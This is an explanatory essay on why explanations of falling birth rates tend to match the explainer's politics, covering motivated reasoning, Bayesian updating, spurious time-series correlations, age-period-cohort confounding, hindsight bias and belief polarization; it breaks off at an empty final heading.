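# Why explanations of social trends tend to match the explainer's existing views

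## The pattern, and the ideas needed to discuss it

A social trend is a lasting change in a measured feature of a population, such as its birth rate or its homicide rate. Journalists, politicians and scholars on both the left and the right often attribute such changes to causes that fit what they already believed about politics, morals or economics. When crime rises, people who favour strict policing tend to blame lenient policing, while people who favour more spending on poor districts tend to blame poverty.

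Birth rates are a good case for studying how people's explanations of social trends tend to match their existing views. They have fallen in almost all high-income countries. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, the economists Kearney and Levine (2025) attribute the fall to a complex mix of changing norms, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about the causes.

A conservative writer described her own part in that argument in *Falling Birthrates Are A Mystery* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank on marriage and the family. When she first saw the figures, she felt sure that births were falling because other people had failed to embrace her "preferred political program", and that births would shoot up if everyone adopted a culture friendlier to families, and to mothers in particular. Later she noticed that most people did the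 same with their own programmes. Conservatives blamed feminism and the collapse of marriage, progressives blamed expensive child care and fathers who did too little housework, housing advocates blamed property prices, and environmentalists blamed the climate crisis. She compared the birth figures to a Rorschach test, in which psychologists ask people what they see in inkblots.

Real cases for her list are easy to find. Dutta-Gupta's *Freedom to Raise Children*, a paper for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, says stable jobs, affordable child care and housing, paid leave and reproductive health care would let Americans have the families they want. The conservative Washington Examiner's *The fertility crisis isn't an economic problem. It's a cultural one* (2026) gives its answer in its title. *Feminism Against Fertility*, an essay in the conservative religious magazine First Things, blames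 a retreat, led by women, from marriage, parenthood and other binding relationships of care. The essay also criticises social conservatives who focus on marriage alone and praise schemes to promote it, so the camps are not uniform, but its own explanation suits a conservative religious magazine about as well.

Cases like these show that the pattern exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because anyone who looks for matching examples can find them. Part of the match is also true by definition, since a housing advocate is more or less someone who thinks high housing costs do a great deal of harm. The people who speak up are also not a representative sample. According to NPR's *As birthrates tumble, some progressives say the left needs to offer ideas* (2026), a growing number of researchers and left-leaning thinkers worry that progressive leaders have largely stayed out of the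 public discussion and left it to the right. Someone with no favourite cause has little reason to write an opinion piece about birth rates, so published explanations are probably more partisan than the ones people hold privately.

### Whether it is happening, why, and what to do

Arguments about a trend usually mix the questions of whether it is real, what caused it, and what to do about it. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

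Whether the American birth rate has fallen depends on how it is measured. The number people usually quote is a total fertility rate of 1.57, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole life at this year's birth rates for each age. If many women put off having children until their thirties, this rate drops while they wait, even if they all end up with as many children as their mothers had. CCPR (2026), the population research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that its director, the economist Martha Bailey, made this point to the *Wall Street Journal*, saying that the average among women who have finished having children has stayed closer to 1.9 or 2. Pew Research Center's *Is U.S. fertility at an all-time low?* (2026) also answers that it depends on the measure.

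Bailey's figure is also limited, because it covers only women who have finished having children, and the worry is mostly about women now in their twenties. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, avoided this problem by using a national survey of family life to compare women of different generations at the same age. They found that the newer generations were less likely to have had any children. So there does seem to be a real decline in the United States, but its size depends a good deal on the measure. A commentator who quotes 1.57 in support of an alarmed view and one who quotes 1.9 in support of a relaxed view may both be quoting correctly.

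A cause of a trend is something without which the trend would have been smaller or would not have happened. By this definition a trend can have several causes, each responsible for a share, and "the cause is housing" usually means that housing has the biggest share. Much of the disagreement over birth rates is about the size of these shares, although people rarely put it that way.

Deciding what to do about a trend depends on values as well as facts, starting with whether the trend is bad at all. People can easily let that judgment decide what they count as a cause. The sociologist Philip Cohen makes this complaint about *Inconceivable*, a 2026 book by the journalist Anna Louie Sussman that connects low birth rates to insecurity. Cohen (2026), in *Inconceivable takes insecurity too far*, summarizes Sussman's account as "Bad things cause birth rates to fall" and objects that it omits the good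 things that also lower them. These might include longer schooling for girls and better contraception. A reader who sees the fall purely as a loss will tend to look for bad causes and may miss the good ones.

### Beliefs before and after the evidence

Two people can look at the same figures, make no mistake in their reasoning, and still name different causes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to see how. It needs three terms. A person's prior is how probable she thinks a claim is before seeing a given piece of evidence. Her posterior is how probable she thinks it is after taking that evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. If she states her beliefs as odds between two rival explanations, then

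posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take an invented case. A reader thinks it three times as probable that housing costs are the main cause of a fall in births as that later marriage is. Her prior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of housing. She then learns that births fell just as steeply in regions where rents stayed flat, and she judges this finding six times as probable if later marriage is the main cause. The likelihood ratio for housing is therefore 1/6, and the sum is

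3 × 1/6 = 1/2

Her odds on housing are now 1 to 2. If she considers only those two explanations, her confidence in housing has fallen from 75 per cent to about 33. A second reader who started at 30 to 1 and agreed about the likelihood ratio would finish at 5 to 1 and still blame housing, with equally sound arithmetic.

The news that births have fallen would not have changed either of their views. Both explanations predict a fall, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a long review of the psychological research, calls evidence "diagnostic" when it fits one hypothesis better than its competitors. Evidence that fits several hypotheses equally well is not diagnostic between them. The review also reports that people often ask only how well an observation fits their own hypothesis, without comparing it with the alternatives.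 A commentator who points out that births fell while rents rose still has to ask how likely the same figures would be if rents had nothing to do with the fall in births.

The reader had to judge the "six times" in the example from what she knew about rents, marriage and the regions in question, because nobody can look it up. A different reader might have said two times or ten. Using the formula keeps her beliefs consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether the numbers she put into it are accurate.

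### Reasoning toward a conclusion

The formula also has no place for what the reader would like to be true. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way biased by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), is the standard statement of the idea. It defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning, and separates two kinds. Someone with an accuracy motive wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional motive wants a particular answer.

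Kunda was replying to an objection that had badly damaged the field in the 1970s. Critics had pointed out that every existing experiment could be explained without assuming that people's wishes affected their reasoning. People might reach flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Under Kunda's definition, a conclusion reached this way is not motivated reasoning, even if it is convenient or false, because the wish did not produce it. Kunda concluded that some experiments do escape the objection, largely because the experimenters assigned people's wishes at random. The writer of the essay on birth rates says that her first explanation "aligned perfectly with my ideological commitments", but neither she nor a reader can tell from the alignment alone whether she wanted the explanation to be true or merely found it likely.

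Kunda also argued that people with a directional motive still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. But the motive biases their search for material, so they remember the facts and rules that help and don't notice that they have left others out. In Kunda's example, a student who wants to believe she will do well academically may recall more successes than failures and feel that she has been fair. If this is right, motivated explanations of a social trend should usually be plausible and have real facts behind them. A conservative who blames a trend on the decline of marriage can point to a real decline.

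The boundary between wishing and expecting is blurred, as Kunda acknowledged. Giving up a long-held belief can be unpleasant in itself, so an expectation that seems dispassionate may be partly a wish. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a recent review, treats telling the two apart as one of the field's open problems, because people so often believe what they want to be true. According to the review, the same person can also have strong accuracy motives and strong directional motives at the same time. A commentator who sincerely wants the truth about birth rates may also badly want a particular answer.

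People often use "confirmation bias" and "motivated reasoning" interchangeably. Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds or a hypothesis one is considering. As Nickerson uses the term, the person usually does this without noticing, unlike a lawyer arguing for a client. It differs from motivated reasoning mainly in that the person need not want the belief to be true. For example, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triplets. They presumably did not care what the rule was, but many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried only triplets that fit that guess. If the rule was "any numbers increasing in size", every test came back positive and they never learned that they were wrong.

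People can also want a claim to be true without already believing it. A tenant who hears for the first time that rent control might raise the birth rate may hope that it does, but has no existing belief to confirm. In politics, the wish and the belief usually occur together, because partisans believe their theories of what has gone wrong with the country and would hate to lose them.

### Where the match could come from

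Suppose a conservative blames feminism for falling births and a progressive blames the price of child care. At least four things could explain this, and all of them could be true at once.

The evidence may be too weak to decide between the two explanations. If everything either person has seen has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it is about equally likely under both explanations, neither has much reason to change her mind, and each will keep her original explanation. This would happen even to people with no political feelings.

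Two people may have different priors, and good reasons for them. Someone who has spent years reading about how household budgets shape family decisions will start out giving more weight to the price of child care than someone who has spent years reading about religion and marriage.

They may also know different things, because of their training and what they choose to read. Bradley and colleagues are a useful case because politics is not the obvious explanation for what they stress. Their team includes an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, two people from law firms, and a researcher at the Marine Biological Association. They accept that the youngest women want children much less than earlier generations did, but they say their main contribution is to add that the medical difficulty of having children has risen in every generation since the baby boomers. Their keywords include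 "microplastic" and "IVF". A team of labour economists would probably have chosen different keywords.

Finally, explainers may want their conclusions to be true. The cause they favour can make their own side look good, put the blame on the other side, or support a policy they have long wanted. The first three sources could produce the whole pattern without this wish, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of it. People who make the usual accusation ("you only say that because you're a conservative") overlook the other sources, and they tend to accuse only people they already disagree with.

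None of the four settles whether an explanation is correct. People adopt political programmes partly because of what they think causes what. Someone who comes to believe that housing costs damage family life may become a housing advocate as a result, and her explanation of falling births will then match her politics. Nearly every serious explanation for the fall in births would also please some group if it were true. Whether the largest cause turns out to be feminism, child care, property prices or climate anxiety, somebody will have been saying so all along for reasons that had little to do with the evidence.

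## Why one trend fits many causes

People usually support their favourite cause of a trend by showing that the two moved together. They might chart falling births alongside rising rents or falling church attendance. This is weak evidence, because almost any two things that rise or fall steadily for years will look related.

### Unrelated lines that move together

In an address to the Royal Statistical Society, *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the statistician Udny Yule compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for the years 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.95, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one.

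Yule remarked that anyone with some ingenuity can "rationalize very nearly anything". He gave a mock explanation for the correlation between church weddings and deaths, in which the spread of scientific thinking had reduced the weddings and the progress of science had reduced the deaths. He thought the correlation meant nothing and would disappear if anyone could follow the two series for much longer.

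The usual test fails here because it treats each year's death rate as independent of the last, when each year starts from roughly where the previous one ended. Suppose two people in different towns each toss a coin ten times and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. In an invented example, the first person's totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and the second person's are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4. The totals have a correlation of 0.72, although neither coin can affect the other. The tosses themselves have a correlation of −0.43, because the coins landed on opposite sides more often than not. The totals are correlated only because both people happened to throw more heads than tails. Statisticians call this kind of running total a random walk.

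Yule's experiments suggest that a run like that isn't very unusual, even if it looks picked to make the point. He drew numbers from −9 to 9 out of a bag and kept a running total over each set of ten draws. Of 600 pairs of these running totals, about one in five had a correlation beyond ±0.7, compared with about one in fifty for plain random numbers. He also tried series in which a rise tends to follow a rise and a fall tends to follow a fall, and more than a third of those correlations were beyond ±0.9. Birth rates, rents and church attendance are probably closer to this last kind, since each tends to keep moving the same way for years.

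In the 1970s economists were still mistaking unrelated trends for related ones, and Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this can happen. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested each pair for a relationship at the 5 per cent level. A sound test would wrongly find a relationship in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but theirs found one in about three quarters. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the test found a relationship 96 per cent of the time, and on average the five appeared to account for nearly 60 per cent of the variation. So a commentator who lists several causes of a trend can expect a better fit than one who lists a single cause, even if none of the causes matters.

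Collecting more years of data doesn't help. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) proved that even correlations that use only the order of the values, and so ignore how far a series has drifted, stay widely spread around zero however long the series are. The ordinary correlation does too. But the correlation needed to pass a conventional significance test shrinks as the data grow. With 2,000 observations, one such test counts anything beyond 0.044 as significant. The chance of a false finding therefore approaches certainty as the series get longer.

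Comparing year-to-year changes instead of levels removes much of the problem. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the rate of false findings dropped to between 2 and 10 per cent. They also cite a study that related British consumption to spending and the money supply between 1947 and 1962. The fit was almost perfect for levels and nonexistent for changes. They did not consider the method a complete solution, and for one other type of series it still gave about twice as many false findings as it should. The method may also hide some real causes of social trends, because a cause that works slowly, as a decline in religion might, could leave hardly any trace in yearly changes.

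A strong correlation between two drifting series is about as likely when neither causes the other as when one does, so a chart of them should barely change anyone's beliefs.

### One country, one fall

A table of birth rates for the last twenty years seems to contain twenty pieces of evidence. Granger and Newbold explain why it contains far fewer: in a smooth series each new figure is so close to the one before that it adds little. They use a formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall for two unrelated series of T years. If φ is the correlation between one year's figure and the next within each series, the average squared correlation between the two series is about

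(1/T) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

With 20 years and φ = 0.9, this average is a little under a half. If the years were independent, it would be 1/20. Two or three independent years would be expected to give an average of nearly a half, so by this measure most of the twenty figures add little new information.

The American birth rate since 2007 is a case of this. It gives plenty of yearly figures but more or less one long fall, and several possible causes arrived at about the same time. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007 and a deep recession began that December. From 2012 a new health law required most private insurance plans to cover contraception without charge. If births fell by 20 per 1,000 women, and a, b and c are the amounts due to the recession, smartphones and cheaper contraception, then the national figures show only that

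a + b + c = 20

This has endless solutions, including three in which one cause did everything. (It also assumes that the three amounts simply add up and that nothing else mattered.)

The timing of the decline in births could narrow down the causes a little, but people can adjust their explanations to fit it. Births kept falling after the economy recovered, which seems to count against the recession as the cause. Someone who blames the recession can reply that couples who had put off children never caught up. Someone who blames smartphones can assume whatever delay fits between the spread of phones and a change in how people meet. Separating the causes requires comparing places or groups that they reached at different times, and such comparisons have their own difficulties.

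### Age, year and generation

More detailed figures can leave the same kind of ambiguity. A birth rate might change because of something about the times that affects everybody, or because each new generation differs from the last. Demographers call the first a period effect and the second a cohort effect, and they separate both from the effect of age. The trouble is that

year = birth year + age

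so any two of these fix the third. Nobody can compare two women of the same age, in the same year, who belong to different generations.

The following invented table gives births per 1,000 women.

| Age | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 30 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

One explanation is that the times changed. The normal rates at ages 20, 30 and 40 are 100, 120 and 50, and each decade after 2000 lowers them all by 10. The rate for women aged 30 in 2020 is then 120 − 20 = 100, which matches the table.

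In a rival explanation, based on generations, the normal rates are 120, 130 and 50, and women have 10 fewer births per 1,000 for each decade between 1960 and their birth. Women who were 30 in 2020 were born in 1990, three decades after 1960, so their rate is 130 − 30 = 100. The two explanations give the same rate in this cell and in each of the other eight.

The two explanations differ on the effect of ageing. In the table, the rate for women born in 1980 rose from 100 at age 20 to 110 at age 30. In the generational explanation, ageing raised the rate by 10. In the other, ageing raised it by 20 and changes over the decade lowered it by 10. No observation of these women can show which explanation is right, because they could not get older without time passing.

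*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the general rule that adding any amount s to the yearly slopes of both the age and cohort effects, and subtracting s from the slope of the period effect, leaves every predicted figure unchanged. In the example, s = −1 turns the story about the times into the story about generations, and s = −0.5 gives a compromise between them. All values of s fit the data equally well.

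Someone who thinks young people have absorbed the wrong values will probably prefer the generational explanation, and someone who worries about the cost of living will probably blame the times. They would also disagree about the future. Suppose whatever was lowering births stopped getting worse in 2020. If the cause was the times, the rates would stay at 80, 100 and 30. If it was generational, and every later generation resembled the women born in 2000, the rate at age 30 would still fall to 90 by 2030 and the rate at 40 to 20, as later-born women reached those ages.

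The comparison by Bradley and colleagues between generations of American women at the same age has this limit as well. Women from a newer generation turn 25 in a later year, so the comparison can't show whether a difference comes from their generation or from the times.

Researchers get an answer by adding an assumption. According to *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a paper on the fall in Puerto Rico's birth rate, one common choice is to assume that two neighbouring groups, such as the two youngest age groups, have the same effect. The paper warns that such assumptions need a basis in theory, because they change the estimates. An analyst's existing views can influence the choice without anyone noticing, because it looks technical.

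*Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that only the straight-line parts of age, period and cohort effects are impossible to separate. Data can therefore help explain bends in a trend. If births dropped at every age in one year and recovered the next, a steady difference between generations could not have produced that pattern. But people usually argue about the long, steady part of a decline.

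*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises the more basic objection that separate, additive effects of age, period and cohort may not exist. On this view, a generation differs from others because the same events reached its members at a different age. A recession might lead 25-year-olds to delay having children but hardly affect 45-year-olds, and the 25-year-olds would then look like a distinctive generation. If this is right, asking whether the times or the generation caused a trend is partly a bad question, though it still matters whether the recession or something else caused the delay.

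### What a cause's share means

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how much of a trend to put down to each cause. If a cause is something without which the fall would have been smaller, then

share = (actual fall − fall without the cause) / actual fall

These shares need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose high rents alone would have lowered births by 4 per 1,000 women, and later marriage alone by 6, but the two together lowered them by 20. This could happen if high rents make couples wait three years before having a child, since the delay matters much more to couples aged 38 than to couples aged 24. Without high rents, births would have fallen by 6, so the share of rents is 14/20, or 70 per cent. By the same method, the share of later marriage is 80 per cent.

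The opposite happens when two causes prevent the same births. Suppose smartphones alone would lower teenage births by 16, because teenagers who stay home on their phones have less sex, and cheaper contraception alone would also lower them by 16. Together they lower births by only 20, because contraception doesn't further protect a teenager who isn't having sex. Removing either one leaves a fall of 16.

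| | Rents and later marriage | Smartphones and contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with both causes | 20 | 20 |
| Fall with the first alone | 4 | 16 |
| Fall with the second alone | 6 | 16 |
| Share of the first | 70% | 20% |
| Share of the second | 80% | 20% |
| Total of the shares | 150% | 40% |

In the first case, a housing advocate who says rents account for 70 per cent of the fall and a conservative who says later marriage accounts for 80 per cent would both be right, though each might think the other was exaggerating. In the second case, someone could show correctly that smartphones and contraception each account for only a fifth of the fall, and wrongly conclude that something else must explain the remaining 60 per cent.

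Introducing the causes one at a time makes the shares add up, but the shares then depend on the order. If rents come first, they account for 4 of the 20 and later marriage accounts for the other 16. If later marriage comes first, it accounts for 6 and rents account for 14. So rents explain either 20 per cent or 70 per cent of the same fall. Averaging the two orders gives 45 per cent, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show what would happen to births if rents came down.

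"Without the cause" can also mean several things. In a world without smartphones, everybody might still have the internet at home, or they might have neither, and births might differ between the two. A cause of low births also need not be a cause of falling births. The United States had no national paid parental leave in 2007 and still had none in 2020. That may well have kept births lower throughout that period, but something that stayed the same can only help explain a change if its effect depended on something that did change, such as the number of mothers with jobs.

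### Findings that look obvious either way

With so many causes available, people can usually find an explanation for whatever happened, and once they have it, the outcome seems natural. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this in 1949, in a review of *The American Soldier*, a very large study of American soldiers in the Second World War. In the main passage, quoted in Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, he lists several statements as if they were the study's findings, including that better-educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less-educated men, that men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and that Southerners stood the heat of the South Sea Islands better than Northerners. He asks why anyone should spend so much money establishing such obvious things, then tells the reader that the study found the opposite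 of every statement.

It is easy to think of reasons why the false versions would be true. Rural men, for instance, were used to hard living, so army life would have been less of a shock to them. Reasons for the true versions are almost as easy to find. City men, for example, were more used to crowds and to taking orders from strangers.

Lazarsfeld's passage was a rhetorical device, and he did not measure how many readers it fooled. *Hindsight Devalues Science*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1983 study by Daphna Baratz that came closer to measuring this. Baratz gave college students either a real finding or its opposite. For example, some read that people spend a larger part of their income in good times, and others read that they spend a smaller part. The students tended to say they would have predicted whichever one they saw.

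The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on the subject. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave students in Israel short accounts of little-known events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. He told some students no outcome and told the others that one of the four had happened, which was untrue for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

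Students who had learned no outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who had learned no outcome, by about 11 percentage points on average. Their beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it much more relevant than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

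In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. The effect was only slightly smaller, at about 9 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome would answer, and their guesses showed much the same hindsight effect. So the students apparently could not tell how much knowing the outcome had influenced them, or could not undo that influence.

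Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that promotes open research, lists three in its replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT counts the attempts by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025) as failures. Seda and colleagues concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that the original experiment replicates poorly. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies added the same unusual question about symptoms of depression and may share data. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and Fischhoff's original groups of about 20 students each were too small to estimate it precisely.

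Another experiment, by Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977, is closer to what happens when people read about a social trend. Participants read descriptions of scientific studies, and those who also saw the results found them less surprising than those who had to imagine them. Chen and colleagues also repeated this experiment, with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists the replication as successful, with an effect of 0.40.

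Some of the change in people's estimates may be sensible. Fischhoff pointed out that learning of a Gurkha victory might teach a reader something real about colonial wars. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated the populations of countries. Learning some of the true figures shifted their memory of their earlier guesses, but it also improved their guesses about other countries. On this account, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning. But a person who misremembers what she expected will not notice when she was wrong, so she will have less reason to doubt the theory behind her expectation.

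Many of the proposed causes of falling birth rates could also have explained a rise. A recession leaves couples with less money for a child, but a woman who has lost her job gives up no wages by staying at home with a baby. Rising house prices hurt renters but make homeowners richer. Someone who finds it obvious that a recession lowered births could try writing down the explanation she would have given if births had risen. If it comes to her just as easily, her explanation of the fall is not much evidence that the recession caused it.

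## How different starting beliefs lead to different causes

Evidence that fits every cause equally well leaves people believing what they believed before. Evidence that fits one cause better should change their minds, but two people may need a lot of it to reach the same answer, even if both reason correctly and neither cares what the answer is.

### Two commentators and one study

Suppose Ruth and Martin agree that the main cause of falling births is the cost of raising children, a change in culture, or smartphones. Ruth, who studies household budgets, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is cost, 20 per cent that it is culture and 20 per cent that it is smartphones. Martin, who studies religion and marriage, puts the chances at 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Then a study finds that births fell almost as fast in towns where child care stayed cheap as in other towns. Both think the study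 had a 30 per cent chance of finding this if cost is the main cause, and a 50 per cent chance if either culture or smartphones is.

Bayes' rule works much the same way with three causes as with two. Ruth multiplies each of her priors by the chance of the finding under that cause, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for cost and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for each of the other two causes. She then divides each result by the total, 0.38, so that her posteriors add up to 100 per cent. Martin does the same with his priors.

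| | Cost | Culture | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding under each cause | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruth before | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Ruth after | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Martin before | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Martin after | 13% | 65% | 22% |

After the study, Ruth lowered her confidence in cost by 13 points, but she still thinks it is the most likely cause. Martin is a little surer of culture than he was. Someone who heard only their conclusions might suspect that Ruth had ignored the study.

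Each study of this kind multiplies Ruth's odds favoring cost over culture by 3/5. She starts at 3 to 1, and the odds fall to 1.8 after one study, 1.08 after two and 0.65 after three. So she needs three independent studies before she thinks culture is more likely than cost. Three studies that use the same towns and birth records would give her little more evidence than one.

Even a hundred of these studies would not make Ruth and Martin agree. After three, Ruth puts the probabilities of cost, culture and phones at 24, 38 and 38 per cent, and Martin puts them at 5, 71 and 24. The studies have made both of them doubt cost, but the results are equally likely whether the cause is culture or phones, so Martin still thinks culture three times as likely as phones and Ruth still thinks them equally likely. To settle that, they need a study whose results would differ between those two causes.

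### Blaming the source

Ruth could also have doubted the study. A theory about birth rates predicts what a study will find only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as the belief that a data source is reliable. When a prediction fails, the theory or one of these assumptions must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes how astronomers dealt with this problem. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune the next year. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and astronomers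 had to give up Newton's theory instead. Both explanations probably looked reasonable when Le Verrier proposed them.

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to work out how much of the blame the theory should take. It assumes that the surprising report could not have appeared if the theory were right and the source sound, and was certain to appear otherwise. Then

confidence after = confidence before × (1 − trust) / (1 − trust × confidence before)

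where trust is how probable the person thinks it is, if the theory is right, that the source is sound. Suppose Ruth, Martin and a lifelong campaigner for cheaper child care all read a report that flatly contradicts the theory that cost is the main cause. All three trust the source at 80 per cent, whichever cause is right. For Ruth, the sum is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.52 = 0.23.

| | Confidence in cost | Trust in the source |
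|---|---|---|
| Martin | 20% → 5% | 80% → 76% |
| Ruth | 60% → 23% | 80% → 62% |
| Campaigner | 95% → 79% | 80% → 17% |

The campaigner keeps most of her confidence and stops trusting the source. Her reasoning is sound. If she is nearly sure of something and a fairly reliable source denies it, the source is probably wrong, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that put their kitchen at 60°C. But the three readers now disagree about the source as well as about birth rates, and the campaigner will give the source less weight in future.

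The formula favours the theory because it is based on the assumption that an unsound source would always produce this particular error. Bad data can be wrong in any direction. If an unsound source had only a one in ten chance of reporting this result, the campaigner's confidence should fall from 95 per cent to about 28 per cent. An excuse therefore protects a theory well only if it explains why the source went wrong in that direction. A survey's small size usually doesn't explain this, but the omission of families who moved away to have children might.

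People sometimes create distrust on purpose. One of Gershman's examples is the tobacco industry's long campaign against research on smoking. Such a campaign can work without refuting any study, because it lowers trust in all of them. Gershman doesn't claim that people who resist evidence usually reason this way. He says that motivated reasoning could also explain many of the same cases, and that nobody has settled whether people are rational in this way.

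### When the same report moves people apart

So far Ruth's and Martin's views have always moved in the same direction. When two people instead become surer of their rival views after reading the same thing, psychologists call it belief polarization. They have often treated it as a plain sign of irrationality.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, reply with the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two onlookers agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is the better player.

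Something similar could happen with birth rates. Suppose a government ministry publishes a report saying that the cost of child care had nothing to do with the fall in births. Ruth and Martin agree that an honest ministry would probably say this only if it were true. They also agree that a defensive ministry would be more likely to say it if it were false, because it would then have something to deny. These are the invented chances that the ministry would publish such a report:

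| | If cost is the main cause | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ministry | 10% | 70% |
| Defensive ministry | 80% | 40% |

Martin and Ruth apply the same rule to the same report but move in opposite directions, because Martin thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the ministry is honest and Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. For Martin, the chance of seeing the report is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if cost is the main cause and 0.67 if it isn't, so his confidence that cost is the main cause falls from 20 per cent to 6. For Ruth, the chances are 0.73 and 0.43, so her confidence rises from 60 per cent to 72.

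Jern and colleagues proved when this can happen. If two people are choosing between two explanations and agree on how likely the evidence is under each, they must move in the same direction, however different their priors. They can move apart only if some other belief, such as Ruth's view of the ministry, affects what the evidence means. (With three explanations they can also disagree about the middle one. Evidence that fits phones best and cost worst can make culture more probable to someone who believed in cost and less probable to someone who believed in phones.)

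In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups became more confident in their own view. In a model of this result, a supporter called Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty works, but thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. She can attribute the unwelcome study to the experts' bias, but the welcome one is harder to dismiss because it contradicts what she thinks most experts expect. Her confidence rises from 80 per cent to 88. An opponent called Bob has the opposite beliefs, and his confidence that the death penalty works falls from 20 per cent to 12.

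This shows that a rational person could have reacted as the 1979 participants did, but nobody asked the participants whether they held these beliefs about experts. Some of the other models are harder to accept. In a 1975 experiment, people read a story that undermined Christianity, and strong believers became surer of their faith while weaker believers became less sure. To reproduce this, the model has a secular reader assume that if Jesus were the son of God, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of his followers' faith facing frequent challenges. A modeller who can choose the background beliefs afterwards can easily make almost any reaction look rational.

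Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the background beliefs. They gave 417 people charts showing how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. Nobody had any reason to want one invented disease rather than another. The participants then saw two contradictory test results. For some of them, one result indicated the most common disease in the likelier class and the other a very rare disease. The result indicating the rare disease was probably a false alarm, so these participants should have become surer of their first answer. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43 per cent of this group became surer, compared with 22 per cent of a control group. Without the extra question, the most common reaction in this group was to become less sure instead.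 People seem to follow the rational pattern to some extent, but many don't follow it at all.

The model also shows when discounting becomes unreasonable. Alice thinks the unwelcome study is probably wrong, but she still gives it some weight. If she counted only the welcome one, she would end up 93 per cent sure instead of 88. She would have used her belief to dismiss a study, then treated the lopsided evidence that remained as new support for that belief.

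Ruth's confidence rose when the ministry denied that cost mattered, so it has to fall if the ministry publishes no denial. With the figures above, it would fall from 60 per cent to 42. Someone whose confidence would rise either way is making a worse mistake, because they aren't learning from the evidence. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up.

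### Experts who got it wrong

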